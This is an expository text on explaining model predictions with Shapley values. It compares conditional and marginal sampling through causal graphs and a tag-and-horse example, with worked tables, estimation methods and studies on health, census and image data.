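With three features, the formula averages E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] over the joint distribution p(x₂, x₃). Janzing and colleagues stress that the intervention breaks the link between X₁ and the other features but keeps the one between X₂ and X₃. For instance, pasting tags onto photos would not change how often horses and hurdles appear together. The same reasoning applies when someone sets several features at once, as Shapley values require.

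### Why nobody has to observe the archive

Z does not appear in the adjustment formula. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a medical study with the same structure, in which patients' socioeconomic status affects both their weight and their decision to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. Although the study did not record socioeconomic status, conditioning on weight blocks the backdoor path drug ← status → weight → recovery.

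In the photo collection, the horse has the same role as weight. Someone who knew which photos came from the archive could adjust for Z instead of H. For f = h, the mean output among tagged photos is 0.875 inside the archive and 0.125 outside it. Half of the photos come from each source, so the average is 0.5, as before.

A different archive could have produced the same collection. It might have tagged all of its photos, while no photo from elsewhere had a tag. Horses would appear in 80% of the archive's photos and 20% of the others. Adjusting for Z would then be impossible, because there would be no untagged archive photos to compare with the tagged ones. Adjusting for H would still give 0.5. Nobody could tell from the tags and horses alone which archive was real, but the effect of the tag on the model would be the same in either case.

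An unobserved confounder causes trouble when it has its own arrow into the outcome. The 2019 review *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* gives the path X ← U → Y as a case in which the criterion fails, because the only variable that could block the path is the unobserved U. This cannot happen with a trained model as long as one adjusts for all of its other inputs, because the archive can affect the output of f(t, h) only through t or h. If the software also read the name of the image file, the file name would be a third feature.

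The condition that all inputs be included matters in practice because people often want explanations in terms of things they can name, while an image model works on pixels. Suppose a network also responds to grass, and archive photos usually contain grass. If someone records only tags and horses, the path T ← Z → grass → Y stays open, and the tag will seem to matter even after adjusting for the horse.

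*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) simulates this problem with images of simple shapes. The classifier's output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles appeared more often in images that had a horizontal bar, so they correlated with the output without affecting it. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the recorded features, which made it impossible to block the path from triangles to the output. They used an algorithm that searches for patterns of conditional independence in the data, and it correctly inferred that triangles and the output shared an unrecorded cause. This result is encouraging, but the researchers could check it because they had built the simulation, whereas nobody knows the true graph for real photos.

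### The world and the computation

So far Y has been the output of a program, which is a different variable from the correct label. Confusing the two leads to mistakes about what causes what. Inside the computer, the causal arrows always run from the inputs to the output, but in the world the label may cause the features. Goyal and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a person's intention to write a 7 produces the movements that make the image. Sani and colleagues draw a similar graph for medicine, in which a disease produces the findings on an X-ray and the findings produce the pixels.

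Suppose a model predicts pneumonia partly from a patient's temperature. Entering a lower temperature may lower the predicted risk, but giving the patient a fever-reducing drug will not cure the pneumonia, because the disease causes the fever. An attribution that gives temperature a high score may describe the model correctly, but it does not show that treating the fever would help.

Janzing and colleagues use separate variables for a feature's true value and the number that goes into the program. Normally the two are equal. An intervention on the program changes only the input, so a patient can have a fever of 39 °C while the program receives 37 °C. The calculation then requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output. It doesn't depend on how the true features affect one another or the disease.

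The adjustment formula applies to both graphs, which makes them easy to confuse. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula is identical to the one for a partial dependence plot, a standard chart of how a model's average output varies with one feature. Zhao's later slides, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”* (2024), distinguish explaining a machine from explaining the real world. Using the formula to explain the world requires assuming that no unmeasured confounder remains, which is often doubtful. For a machine that computes its output from X₁ and X₂ alone, the assumption holds automatically. When features cause one another in the world, a partial dependence plot shows what *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) identifies as a natural direct effect, which leaves out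 any effect that one feature has by changing another.

Merging the two graphs can also produce a backdoor path that a trained model does not have. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) studies models that find the object in a photo that matches a written phrase. Such models tend to look for sheep near the centre, because most sheep in the training photos are there. The confounder in the paper's graph is whatever dominates the collection, such as horses on grass. It affects the photos, the phrases, and the locations that annotators marked. Conditioning on the photo blocks the path phrase ← confounder → photo → location, but phrase ← confounder → location stays open.

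That open path helps explain how the model learned its bias. But Huang and colleagues use one variable for both the location annotators marked and the location the model returns. After training, the model computes its answer from the photo and the phrase alone, so the confounder has no separate arrow into that answer.

The same archive can produce both a Clever Hans predictor and a mistaken attribution, but the backdoor path ends at the label L in the first case and at the model's output Y in the second. Annotators label a photo "horse" because they see a horse, so the tag T correlates with L through T ← Z → H → L. A model that learns to use this correlation, such as f = t, has an arrow from T to Y in its computation. The computation of f = h has no such arrow, so the tag correlates with the output only through T ← Z → H → Y. An attribution that credits the tag for this output treats the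 backdoor path as an effect.

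## Conditional sampling and credit for unused features

The definition of Shapley values that made the method popular treats the backdoor path in this way. It fills in unknown features by conditional sampling, which draws them from their distribution given the known ones. If one knows only that a photo has a tag, conditional sampling looks for horses among the tagged photos and leaves out the untagged ones. The value function is

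v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where x_S stands for the values that the features in S have in the input to explain. In words, v(S) is the model's average output over all cases that match the input on those features. The resulting scores are conditional Shapley values, also called observational.

### Why use the conditional mean?

Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional mean partly to stay close to earlier methods based on Shapley values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, add a statistical reason, which is that the conditional mean has the smallest average squared error of all guesses at f(x) that use only the known features. When f = h and the photo has a tag, guessing 0.8 gives an average squared error of 0.16, and guessing 0.5 gives 0.25.

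The conditional mean is therefore a good forecast of the output, but a good forecast does not show what caused the output.

Conditional sampling is also hard to compute, because it requires the distribution of the unknown features for every possible set of known ones. Lundberg and Lee assumed that the features are independent, which lets the software draw the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Their software therefore differed from their definition whenever features were correlated. Aas and colleagues set out to correct the software, but Janzing and colleagues thought that the software was right and the definition was wrong.

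### The tag and the horse again

For a photo with both a tag and a horse, the sound model f = h outputs 1, compared with an average output of 0.5. Since 80% of tagged photos show a horse, v({T}) = 0.8. The horse alone determines the output, so v({H}) and v({T, H}) are both 1. Revealing the tag first raises the expected output by 0.3 and revealing it second adds nothing, so the tag's score is 0.15. Revealing the horse adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, so its score is 0.35.

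The table shows the same calculation for f = t, and for a collection in which half the photos have both a tag and a horse and the other half have neither.

| Model and data | v(∅) | v({T}) | v({H}) | v({T, H}) | Tag's score | Horse's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = h | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| f = t | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| f = h, perfect correlation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
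| f = t, perfect correlation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With f = h, 30% of the credit goes to a tag the model never uses. With f = t, the tag is responsible for the whole 0.5 but is credited with only 0.35, which makes the Clever Hans predictor look partly sound.

A decomposition from Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, shows where these numbers come from. When a feature joins the known ones, the change in v has two parts:

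- The interventional part is the change from setting the feature to its value while the remaining unknown features keep the distribution they had before.
- The dependence part is the further change from updating the distribution of those unknown features to match the new information.

For f = h, setting the tag changes nothing, so the interventional part is 0. Observing the tag raises the probability of a horse from 0.5 to 0.8, so the dependence part is 0.3, which comes from the backdoor path T ← Z → H → Y. If we already know whether there is a horse, the path is blocked and the tag adds nothing. The tag's attribution of 0.15 is the average of 0.3 and 0, so it comes entirely from the backdoor path.

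The horse's 0.35 is entirely interventional, but it is less than 0.5 because, when the tag comes first, the path has already raised the expected output to 0.8, leaving only 0.2 for the horse to add. The path moves 0.15 from the horse to the tag. For f = t, the path H ← Z → T → Y moves the same amount in the other direction.

The feature the model uses still has the higher score in both cases. If half of all photos have a tag, half show a horse, and a share p of the tagged photos show a horse, the gap between the two scores is 1 − p. The gap is 0.5 when the features are independent, 0.2 in this collection, and zero when the features are perfectly correlated.

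At that point, a photo has the tag exactly when it shows a horse. Janzing and colleagues use this case as their main example. Conditional Shapley values are the same for both models, because the models give the same output on every photo in the collection and conditional sampling never produces a tag without a horse.

For a photo with a tag but no horse, the output of f = h is 0, which is 0.5 below average. The tag still gets +0.15, because tagged photos are more likely to contain a horse, and the missing horse gets −0.65. Erasing the tag would not change the output, but someone who read these scores as effects would expect it to fall.

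### A nonzero score does not mean that the model uses the feature

One would expect an attribution to give zero to any feature that cannot affect the model's output. Janzing and colleagues call this property sensitivity, and Sundararajan and Najmi call it Dummy. Conditional Shapley values lack this property, as the tag's score of 0.15 shows.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a model trained on real data. They trained a linear model on ten features from the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Their training method, the Lasso, tends to set coefficients to exactly zero, and the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven features still received nonzero conditional scores.

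Such scores can mislead auditors. Michiels and colleagues imagine a court that predicts reoffending from a convict's earlier offences alone, in a population where race correlates with earlier offences. A conditional attribution gives race a nonzero score, which wrongly suggests that the formula uses race. People sometimes want to know about such indirect associations, as a later section discusses, but the convict cannot tell from the score alone whether the program used his race.

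**Shapley's properties.** This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, whose properties concern v rather than f. For f = h, revealing the tag raises v from 0.5 to 0.8, so the tag is not a null player (one that never changes v), even though changing the tag never changes f. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) cites a distinction by Jethani and colleagues that fits this case. Conditional scores reflect how the output depends on the information a feature carries, not whether the feature appears in the model's formula.

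**Linear models.** The size of the error is easy to calculate for a linear model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features are jointly Gaussian, with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given one feature, the expected value of the other is ρ times the known value. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model does not use the first feature, β₁ is 0 and the feature's score is ρβ₂x₁/2. With ρ = 0.8, β₂ = 10 and both features equal to 1, the unused feature gets 4 and the used one gets 6. If the model also uses an independent third feature with a coefficient of 1 and a value of 1, that feature gets a score of 1 and ranks below the unused one.

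Conditional attribution could also make the opposite error and hide a cue that the model relies on by giving it a score of zero. *Null importance* (2026) points out that although Shapley's rule gives a null player zero, a player who gets zero may still contribute. In the linear model above, let f = 2x₁ − 3x₂, with ρ = 0.8 and both features equal to 1. The formula gives φ₁ = 2 + 0.4 × (−3 − 2) = 0. The first feature raises the output directly, but its correlation with the second, which lowers the output, cancels this exactly.

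### Estimating conditional Shapley values

With two yes-or-no features, one can find the conditional means by counting photos. This does not work for measurements such as income, because two people rarely have exactly the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, where every value in an input is unique in the data. Once any feature is known, the only match is the input itself, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this.

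An estimate therefore has to borrow from cases that are similar but not identical. Aas and colleagues offer several ways to do so.

**Gaussian method.** This method assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian. The unknown features then have a Gaussian distribution too, with mean

μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

Here U is the set of unknown features, and the means μ and the variances and covariances Σ are estimated from the training data. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the known one is 2, the software draws the other from a distribution with mean 1.6 and variance 0.36, and averages the model's outputs over the draws. When the features' individual distributions are far from Gaussian, a variant called the Gaussian copula first transforms each feature to a Gaussian scale, then converts the draws back.

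**Kernel method.** This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and weights the training examples by similarity:

1. Measure the distance D between the input and each training example, using only the known features.
2. Give each example the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ is a number called the bandwidth.
3. Combine the input's known values with each example's values for the unknown features, run the model on each combination, and take the weighted average of the outputs.

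With σ = 0.1, an example at distance 0.1 gets a weight of 0.61 and one at distance 0.3 gets 0.01. A small bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because it relies on a few close matches, while a very large one weights all examples almost equally, which amounts to assuming independence. Close matches also become scarce as the number of known features grows, so Aas and colleagues recommend the kernel method for up to three known features and a Gaussian or copula method for more.

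They tested the methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values accurately. In a test with ten correlated features and skewed distributions, assuming independence gave an average error of 1.182. The error was 0.377 with the Gaussian method, 0.307 with the kernel method, and 0.199 with the two combined.

The choice can matter a great deal. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most according to the combined method lowered it the most according to the method that assumes independence.

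Aas and colleagues trust the combined method more because of the simulations. But they took conditional Shapley values as the truth in them, so the results show only that the new methods estimate those values better. In the tests with ten features, one feature had no influence on the quantity the models learned to predict. Where that feature correlates with the others, its conditional score is generally not zero, so a method that correctly reported no effect would be counted as less accurate. Janzing and colleagues ran their own comparison on linear models, took βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the truth, and found that conditional scores did worse. Neither comparison can show which definition to use, because each was based on one of them.

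Both kinds of score are still in use. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that implements the methods of Aas and colleagues and several newer ones. It includes the independence method for reference but recommends against it. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular SHAP package mainly computes marginal scores, which ignore the known values when filling in the rest. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless calls the conditional version standard. A chart of "SHAP values" may therefore show either kind, and readers need to check which.

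Conditional scores are also more uncertain than charts usually show. In simulations with linear models, Chen and colleagues found that sampling estimates converged more slowly as features became more correlated. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two current packages report conditional importances without confidence intervals that have been proven reliable, and develops a method to provide them.

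### Body mass index in a mortality model

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows sensitivity failing on a large dataset. Chen and colleagues used records of 25,535 people from a US health survey covering 1999 to 2014. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Given one person who died and one who survived, the model ranked the person who died as the higher risk about 77% of the time.

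The researchers then computed conditional Shapley values with the Gaussian method. When they listed only the model's four features, the scores differed slightly from those based on the coefficients. When they added body mass index to the list, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important, although the model was exactly the same. Much of this credit probably came through waist circumference, since people with more body fat tend to have both a larger waist and a higher body mass index:

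body mass index ← body fat → waist circumference → output

A different estimation method might change the amount of credit, but not the correlation that causes it. Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores might help detect models that depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates, though they concede that one could also check those correlations directly.

A conditional score thus depends on which features are listed, including features the model never receives. This also explains Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional scores fail to add up when two models are added. In their example, (x, y) is nearly always (1, 1) or (1, 2), with equal probability, and very rarely (5, 5). At (5, 5), y gets 22.5 for the model y² when y is the only listed feature, and nothing for the model x when x is the only listed feature. For the sum of the models, with both features listed, y gets 13.25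 instead of 22.5.

But the list of features changed partway through the example. With both features listed throughout, y gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25, so Shapley's additivity property holds. The example does show that sensitivity fails, since y gets 2 from a model that uses only x.

### Separating causes of the output from correlates

Sani and colleagues address the same confusion without Shapley values. They use the same method as in the simulation with bars and triangles. They take a table of features that people can name, such as a bird's wing shape, and add the network's output as another column. An algorithm called FCI then searches for causal graphs that fit the table.

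FCI starts by linking every pair of variables, and removes a link when it finds that the two are independent, either overall or among cases that match on some of the other variables. With f = h, for instance, the tag correlates with the output overall but not among photos that all show a horse. From the pattern of independence, FCI works out what it can about the direction of the remaining links. The researchers supply one fact in advance, that the output cannot cause anything in the image. A link between a feature and the output can then take three forms:

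- feature → output: the feature is a cause of the output.
- feature ↔ output: the two share an unrecorded cause, and the feature does not affect the output.
- feature ∘→ output: the feature may be a cause, but the data cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause.

Conditional Shapley values would give credit in all three cases.

Sani and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorted bird photos into nine groups with 87% accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, and it most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. Heatmaps from SHAP and another attribution method, LIME, highlighted the bird but could not separate these features, because wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels.

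Sani and colleagues also examined a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. FCI consistently picked out collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, and infiltration (abnormally dense areas in the lung). They find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the dataset had only 240 images, and they chose the 120 without pneumonia from those whose reports listed no findings. Every recorded finding therefore occurred only in the pneumonia group.

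The method also assumes that a causal effect always leaves a correlation in the data. This assumption fails for the model that returns 1 when a photo has both a tag and a horse or neither. In the original collection, that model returns 1 for 80% of tagged photos and 80% of untagged ones, so FCI would find no correlation between the tag and the output and wrongly remove the link between them.

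## Marginal sampling and the causal argument for it

Conditional sampling credits an unused tag because it uses the tag to guess whether there is a horse. Marginal sampling makes no such guess. It sets the known features to their values in the input to explain, and draws the unknown ones from the data regardless of those values. The value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U)]

where U is the set of unknown features and X_U follows its joint distribution over the whole dataset. The resulting scores are marginal Shapley values, which papers often call interventional.

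### The procedure

The software needs the model, the input x, and a background sample. The background sample is a set of rows from the data, and each row holds all the feature values of one example. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a coalition S, which is the set of features to treat as known.
2. Copy every background row and overwrite the features in S with their values in x.
3. Run the model on the altered rows and average the outputs. This average is v(S).
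4. Repeat for every coalition and combine the averages with Shapley's formula.

Ten photos can represent the tag-and-horse collection: four with both, four with neither, one with only a tag and one with only a horse. Suppose the model is f = h, the photo to explain has both, and only the tag is known. Conditional sampling keeps the five tagged photos, four of which show a horse, so the average is 0.8. Marginal sampling keeps all ten photos and puts a tag on each. Five show a horse, so the average is 0.5, the same as with no features known.

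The table gives the full calculation for this model and three others from earlier sections.

| Model | v(∅) | v({T}) | v({H}) | v({T, H}) | Tag's score | Horse's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| f = t | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tag or horse | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both or neither | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Marginal sampling attributes the sound model's output entirely to the horse and the Clever Hans predictor's entirely to the tag. For a photo with a tag but no horse, the sound model, f = h, returns 0. The tag's score is 0 and the horse's is −0.5, whereas conditional sampling gave the tag +0.15.

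Marginal Shapley values assign zero to any feature the model doesn't use, whatever the model and background sample. Conditional Shapley values lack this property, which is called sensitivity. If f doesn't depend on feature i, overwriting i doesn't change the output for any row. Then v(S ∪ {i}) equals v(S) for every S, so every term in Shapley's formula for i is zero.

Marginal sampling can also distinguish f = h from f = t when tags and horses are perfectly correlated. The two models agree on every photo in such a collection, but marginal sampling also runs them on an input with a tag but no horse, where they disagree. It can tell them apart only by using an input that never occurs in the data. This is the main objection to the method, and the next section discusses it.

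In a linear model, overwriting feature i replaces its average term, βᵢE[Xᵢ], with βᵢxᵢ and leaves the other terms unchanged, whichever features are already known. The score is therefore βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) even when the features are correlated. For f = 2x₁ − 3x₂, with both features equal to 1 and both means 0, the scores are 2 and −3, whereas conditional sampling gave the first feature a score of zero when the correlation was 0.8.

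With many features, software samples the coalitions instead of using them all. Janzing and colleagues describe how KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in the SHAP package, does this. It looks for scores whose sum over each coalition T comes as close as possible to v(T) − v(∅), and it weights the squared errors by

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |T|) × |T| × (d − |T|) ]

where C(d, |T|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three features get a weight of 1/4 and coalitions of two get 1/8. If the algorithm used every coalition and the scores had to add up to the right total, the best fit would be exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP saves time by picking coalitions at random, with probabilities based on these weights.

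### Why the software draws whole rows

When several features are unknown, marginal sampling takes all their values from the same row. Drawing each unknown feature from a different row would destroy the correlations among the unknown features as well as their correlations with the known ones.

Suppose a model returns 1 if a photo has both a tag and a horse, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.4, because 40% of the photos have both. Drawing the two features from separate photos would produce both only 25% of the time, so v(∅) would be 0.25. For a photo with both, each feature would then get 0.375 instead of 0.3. The scores would add up to 0.75, although the model's output is only 0.6 above its average.

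The two ways of drawing give the same result for a linear model, because its average output depends only on the features' means. For other models the results generally differ. Drawing whole rows matches the do-operator better, because setting one feature leaves the correlations among the others intact.

### The background sample

The scores also depend on which rows are in the background sample. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove that the marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values computed with each background row separately. When the calculation uses a single row b, every unknown feature takes its value from b, and the scores split f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's outputs for x and b.

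For the model that requires both a tag and a horse, comparing a photo that has both with one that has neither gives each feature 0.5. Comparing it with one that has only a horse gives the tag 1, and comparing it with one that has only a tag gives the tag 0. Comparing it with another photo that has both also gives the tag 0, since the outputs are equal. The tag's average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3, as before.

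The next table gives feature attributions for the same photo, which has a tag and a horse, against four backgrounds. It uses the archive from the section on backdoor paths, where 90% of photos have a tag and 87.5% show a horse.

| Background | Tag's score for f = t | Horse's score for f = h |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Archive photos | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Photos from elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.875 |
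| Tagged photos | 0 | 0.2 |

The unused feature gets zero in every case. In the bottom row, the tag also gets zero for f = t, even though that model uses only the tag. Every photo in that background has a tag, so overwriting the tag changes nothing. An auditor who suspects a cue should therefore include examples without it in the background.

A single fixed background row can hide features in the same way. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed this with a network that classifies small photos. With an all-black background image, dark pixels got almost no credit, even where they were part of the object, because replacing black with black has no effect. A background of 1,000 random training photos gave dark pixels much more credit. Using the average of all rows as a single background row works for linear models but not in general. The model f = th, which requires both a tag and a horse, outputs 0.25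 on the average row, where each feature is 0.5, but its average output over all rows is 0.4.

Changing the background can also change the question an explanation answers. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network on a US health survey to predict death within 15 years, and explained its output for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. When he was compared with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered more, because older people are less active on average. Neither explanation is wrong, but a doctor would probably find the comparison with other older men more useful.

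The researchers recommend grouping people by features they cannot change to reduce their risk, such as age and sex, and using each person's own group as the background. In a test on older men, scores computed this way better identified which features would change the output if replaced. However, the replacement values were the averages for older men, so the test favoured scores that used older men as the background.

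Sarpong and Commey list other references in use, including a blurred version of an image and a paraphrase of a sentence. Two charts of marginal scores for the same output are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference.

### Earlier uses of the same average

The marginal average is older than its use in Shapley values. Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001, and v(S) is the height of that plot for the features in S at the values x_S. Zhao and Hastie note a property that motivated the plot. If a model adds a function of the features in S to a function of the remaining features, the plot recovers the first function up to an additive constant. If the model multiplies the two functions, the plot recovers the first up to a constant factor. The conditional mean does neither when features are correlated.

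The plot has the same formula as backdoor adjustment, so one can sometimes read it as an effect in the world. Zhao and Hastie tried this with house prices in 506 areas around Boston, training three kinds of model and plotting the predicted price against the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air. Pollution seemed to make little difference until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where the predicted price dropped. To read the drop as an effect of pollution on prices, one has to assume that pollution causes none of the model's other features and that those features block every backdoor path. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

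*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) combined the same kind of average with Shapley values. Its example is a hypothetical moving company whose software decides whom to hire. Men can lift more on average, so gender correlates with hiring even if the software uses only lifting ability. Suppose the software approves 20% of the women. If an analyst replaces each woman's gender with one drawn at random from all applicants, the share stays the same. If the analyst replaces each woman's lifting ability instead, the share rises. The software therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, which can matter in a discrimination case.

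Replacing one feature at a time often leaves a classifier's decision unchanged. In census data on 19,537 people, more than half had no feature whose replacement alone could change the decision about their income. Datta and colleagues therefore replace sets of features, drawing the new values in each set jointly, and use the Shapley value to divide the resulting change among the features. They start from the full input and randomise features, whereas the procedure above starts from the background and fills in known values. For an individual output, the two give the same scores because each order of replacing features is the reverse of an order of revealing them.

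They also trained classifiers on the census data and on a survey of young Americans that records arrests, with and without gender as an input. The influence in the table is the average probability that replacing a person's gender with a random draw changes the decision.

| Data and classifier | Correlation, gender included | Correlation, gender left out | Influence, gender included | Influence, gender left out |
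|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition, so the correlations are more informative. They hardly change when gender is left out, and in one case even rise, so an auditor who looked only at the correlations could not tell which classifiers use gender.

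### The argument premise by premise

Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that Datta and colleagues' paper already contains their ideas, at least implicitly. But it appeared before Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional mean, so it could not object to that definition. Janzing and colleagues make the objection in causal terms:

1. The aim is to explain the program's output, not the disease or default that it predicts.
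2. The program's inputs are separate variables from the object's true features, so one can set an input to a value that the true feature does not have.
3. Dropping a feature means leaving its input alone, so the dropped inputs keep their natural joint distribution.
4. The expected output after setting the inputs in S is therefore the marginal mean: E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_U)].

The last step applies the adjustment formula from the section on backdoor paths to several inputs at once. Each input has its own arrow from a true feature, and no arrow runs from one input to another, so setting the inputs in S does not change the distribution of the remaining inputs, X_U. Averaging f over that distribution gives the marginal mean.

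One can object to the aim of explaining what a program computes. A doctor may care more about what predicts the disease, and a conditional score can be more useful for that. A later section discusses this choice.

A different objection to separating inputs from true features is that people often want to change the feature, not the number in the program. Someone who loses weight may also lower their blood pressure, and the score for the weight input leaves that effect out. Causal Shapley values, covered in a later section, are meant to include such effects. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Their warning is right about changes to a person's actual weight but too strong for changes to the program's inputs, because anyone with access to the program can make those changes and check the result.

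However, it is not always obvious what the inputs are. Chen and colleagues simulate a bank that feeds a fraud score and a credit score, each computed by another model, into its own model of credit risk. An explanation of the bank's model alone attributes much of the prediction to these two scores. An explanation of all three models together attributes that share to the original data, such as the time since an applicant last missed a payment. Both explanations are correct, but they describe different programs.

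Sani and colleagues point out that the variables people want to discuss in images may not be inputs to the model, and the assumption of no unmeasured confounding then fails. The causal argument therefore justifies marginal scores for pixels, and for a table's columns when the model reads them directly, but it does not automatically justify scores for concepts that someone has labelled in the images.

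Advocates of marginal and conditional sampling disagree about what it means to drop a feature, and both of their interpretations are coherent. Aas and colleagues treat a dropped feature as one whose value we don't know, so it makes sense to guess it from the features we do know. Janzing and colleagues treat it as one that nobody has set, so setting the other features should not affect it.

The second meaning still raises the question of what the natural distribution is. *Causal Dependence Plots* takes it to be the values the features had in the explanatory dataset before the intervention, which leaves the choice of dataset open. Some of the resulting combinations of feature values may also be impossible. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence.

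The formula in the last step is a theorem, and it shows that the marginal mean is the effect of an intervention. This is a reason to use the marginal mean in Shapley values only if the scores are meant to describe effects. A Shapley value also averages over many interventions, so it need not match the effect of any single one. For the model that accepts either a tag or a horse, the tag's score is 0.2 for a photo with both, although erasing the tag from that photo does not change the model's output.

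### What conditional scores assume when read as effects

Rozenfeld uses the causal argument to criticize conditional sampling directly. With two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of two sets of scores. One set comes from revealing the first feature before the second, which would suit a world where the first causes the second, and the other comes from the reverse order, as if the second caused the first.

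For f = h and a photo with both a tag and a horse, revealing the tag first gives the tag 0.3 and the horse 0.2, which would make sense if tags made horses appear in photos. Revealing the horse first gives the tag 0 and the horse 0.5, which would make sense if horses produced tags. Averaging over the two orders gives the conditional scores from the previous section, 0.15 for the tag and 0.35 for the horse. In the actual graph, the archive causes both, and neither causes the other.

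Rozenfeld concludes that conditional sampling mistakes correlation for causation and that nobody should use it with correlated features. This criticism applies to anyone who reads the scores as causal effects, but someone who uses them to describe how information about one feature improves a forecast does not have to assume that tags cause horses to appear in images. Rozenfeld also considers the problems of marginal sampling practical ones, caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and expects that developers can at least partly fix them.

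### Can the experiments settle it?

Janzing and colleagues supported their argument with three experiments on linear models, each with 1,000 runs. They took βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the correct score and measured how far the marginal and conditional scores were from it.

The first experiment used three correlated Gaussian features, one with a coefficient of zero. The researchers drew the other coefficients, the correlations and the input at random in each run, and used a sample of 1,000 rows. The second experiment had ten features, three with zero coefficients. In both experiments, the marginal scores were closer to the correct ones, and the most accurate scores were mainly for features that the model did not use.

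The third experiment used 10,299 smartphone sensor recordings of people carrying out everyday activities, with 561 features each. In each run, the researchers picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They ignored the activity labels, but the activity is a common cause of the features, just as the archive is a common cause of the tags and horses. The marginal scores again did better than the conditional scores, which the researchers computed with the kernel method of Aas and colleagues.

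These results were almost guaranteed, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) by definition, whatever the correlations. The researchers were therefore comparing the marginal scores with themselves. The remaining error comes from estimation, mainly from the software averaging over a limited sample. With 1,000 independent rows, the typical error in a mean is about 3% of the feature's standard deviation. A feature with a coefficient of zero has no such error, which explains why those scores were so accurate. In the sensor experiment, the software used the first 1,000 recordings as its background, while the correct scores used means from all 10,299.

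The experiments show that the two definitions can differ noticeably on real data with a common cause. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the kernel method adds estimation error to the conditional scores. The experiments also cannot establish which definition to use, so the case for marginal sampling depends on the causal argument.

### The model stays the same

Marginal sampling removes confounding from the explanation, but it does not repair a Clever Hans predictor. The software runs the trained model on altered rows without changing the model itself. Even when an attribution correctly gives the tag the full 0.5, f = t still misses every horse without a tag. The correlation between tags and labels influenced the model during training, and a different explanation method cannot undo that.

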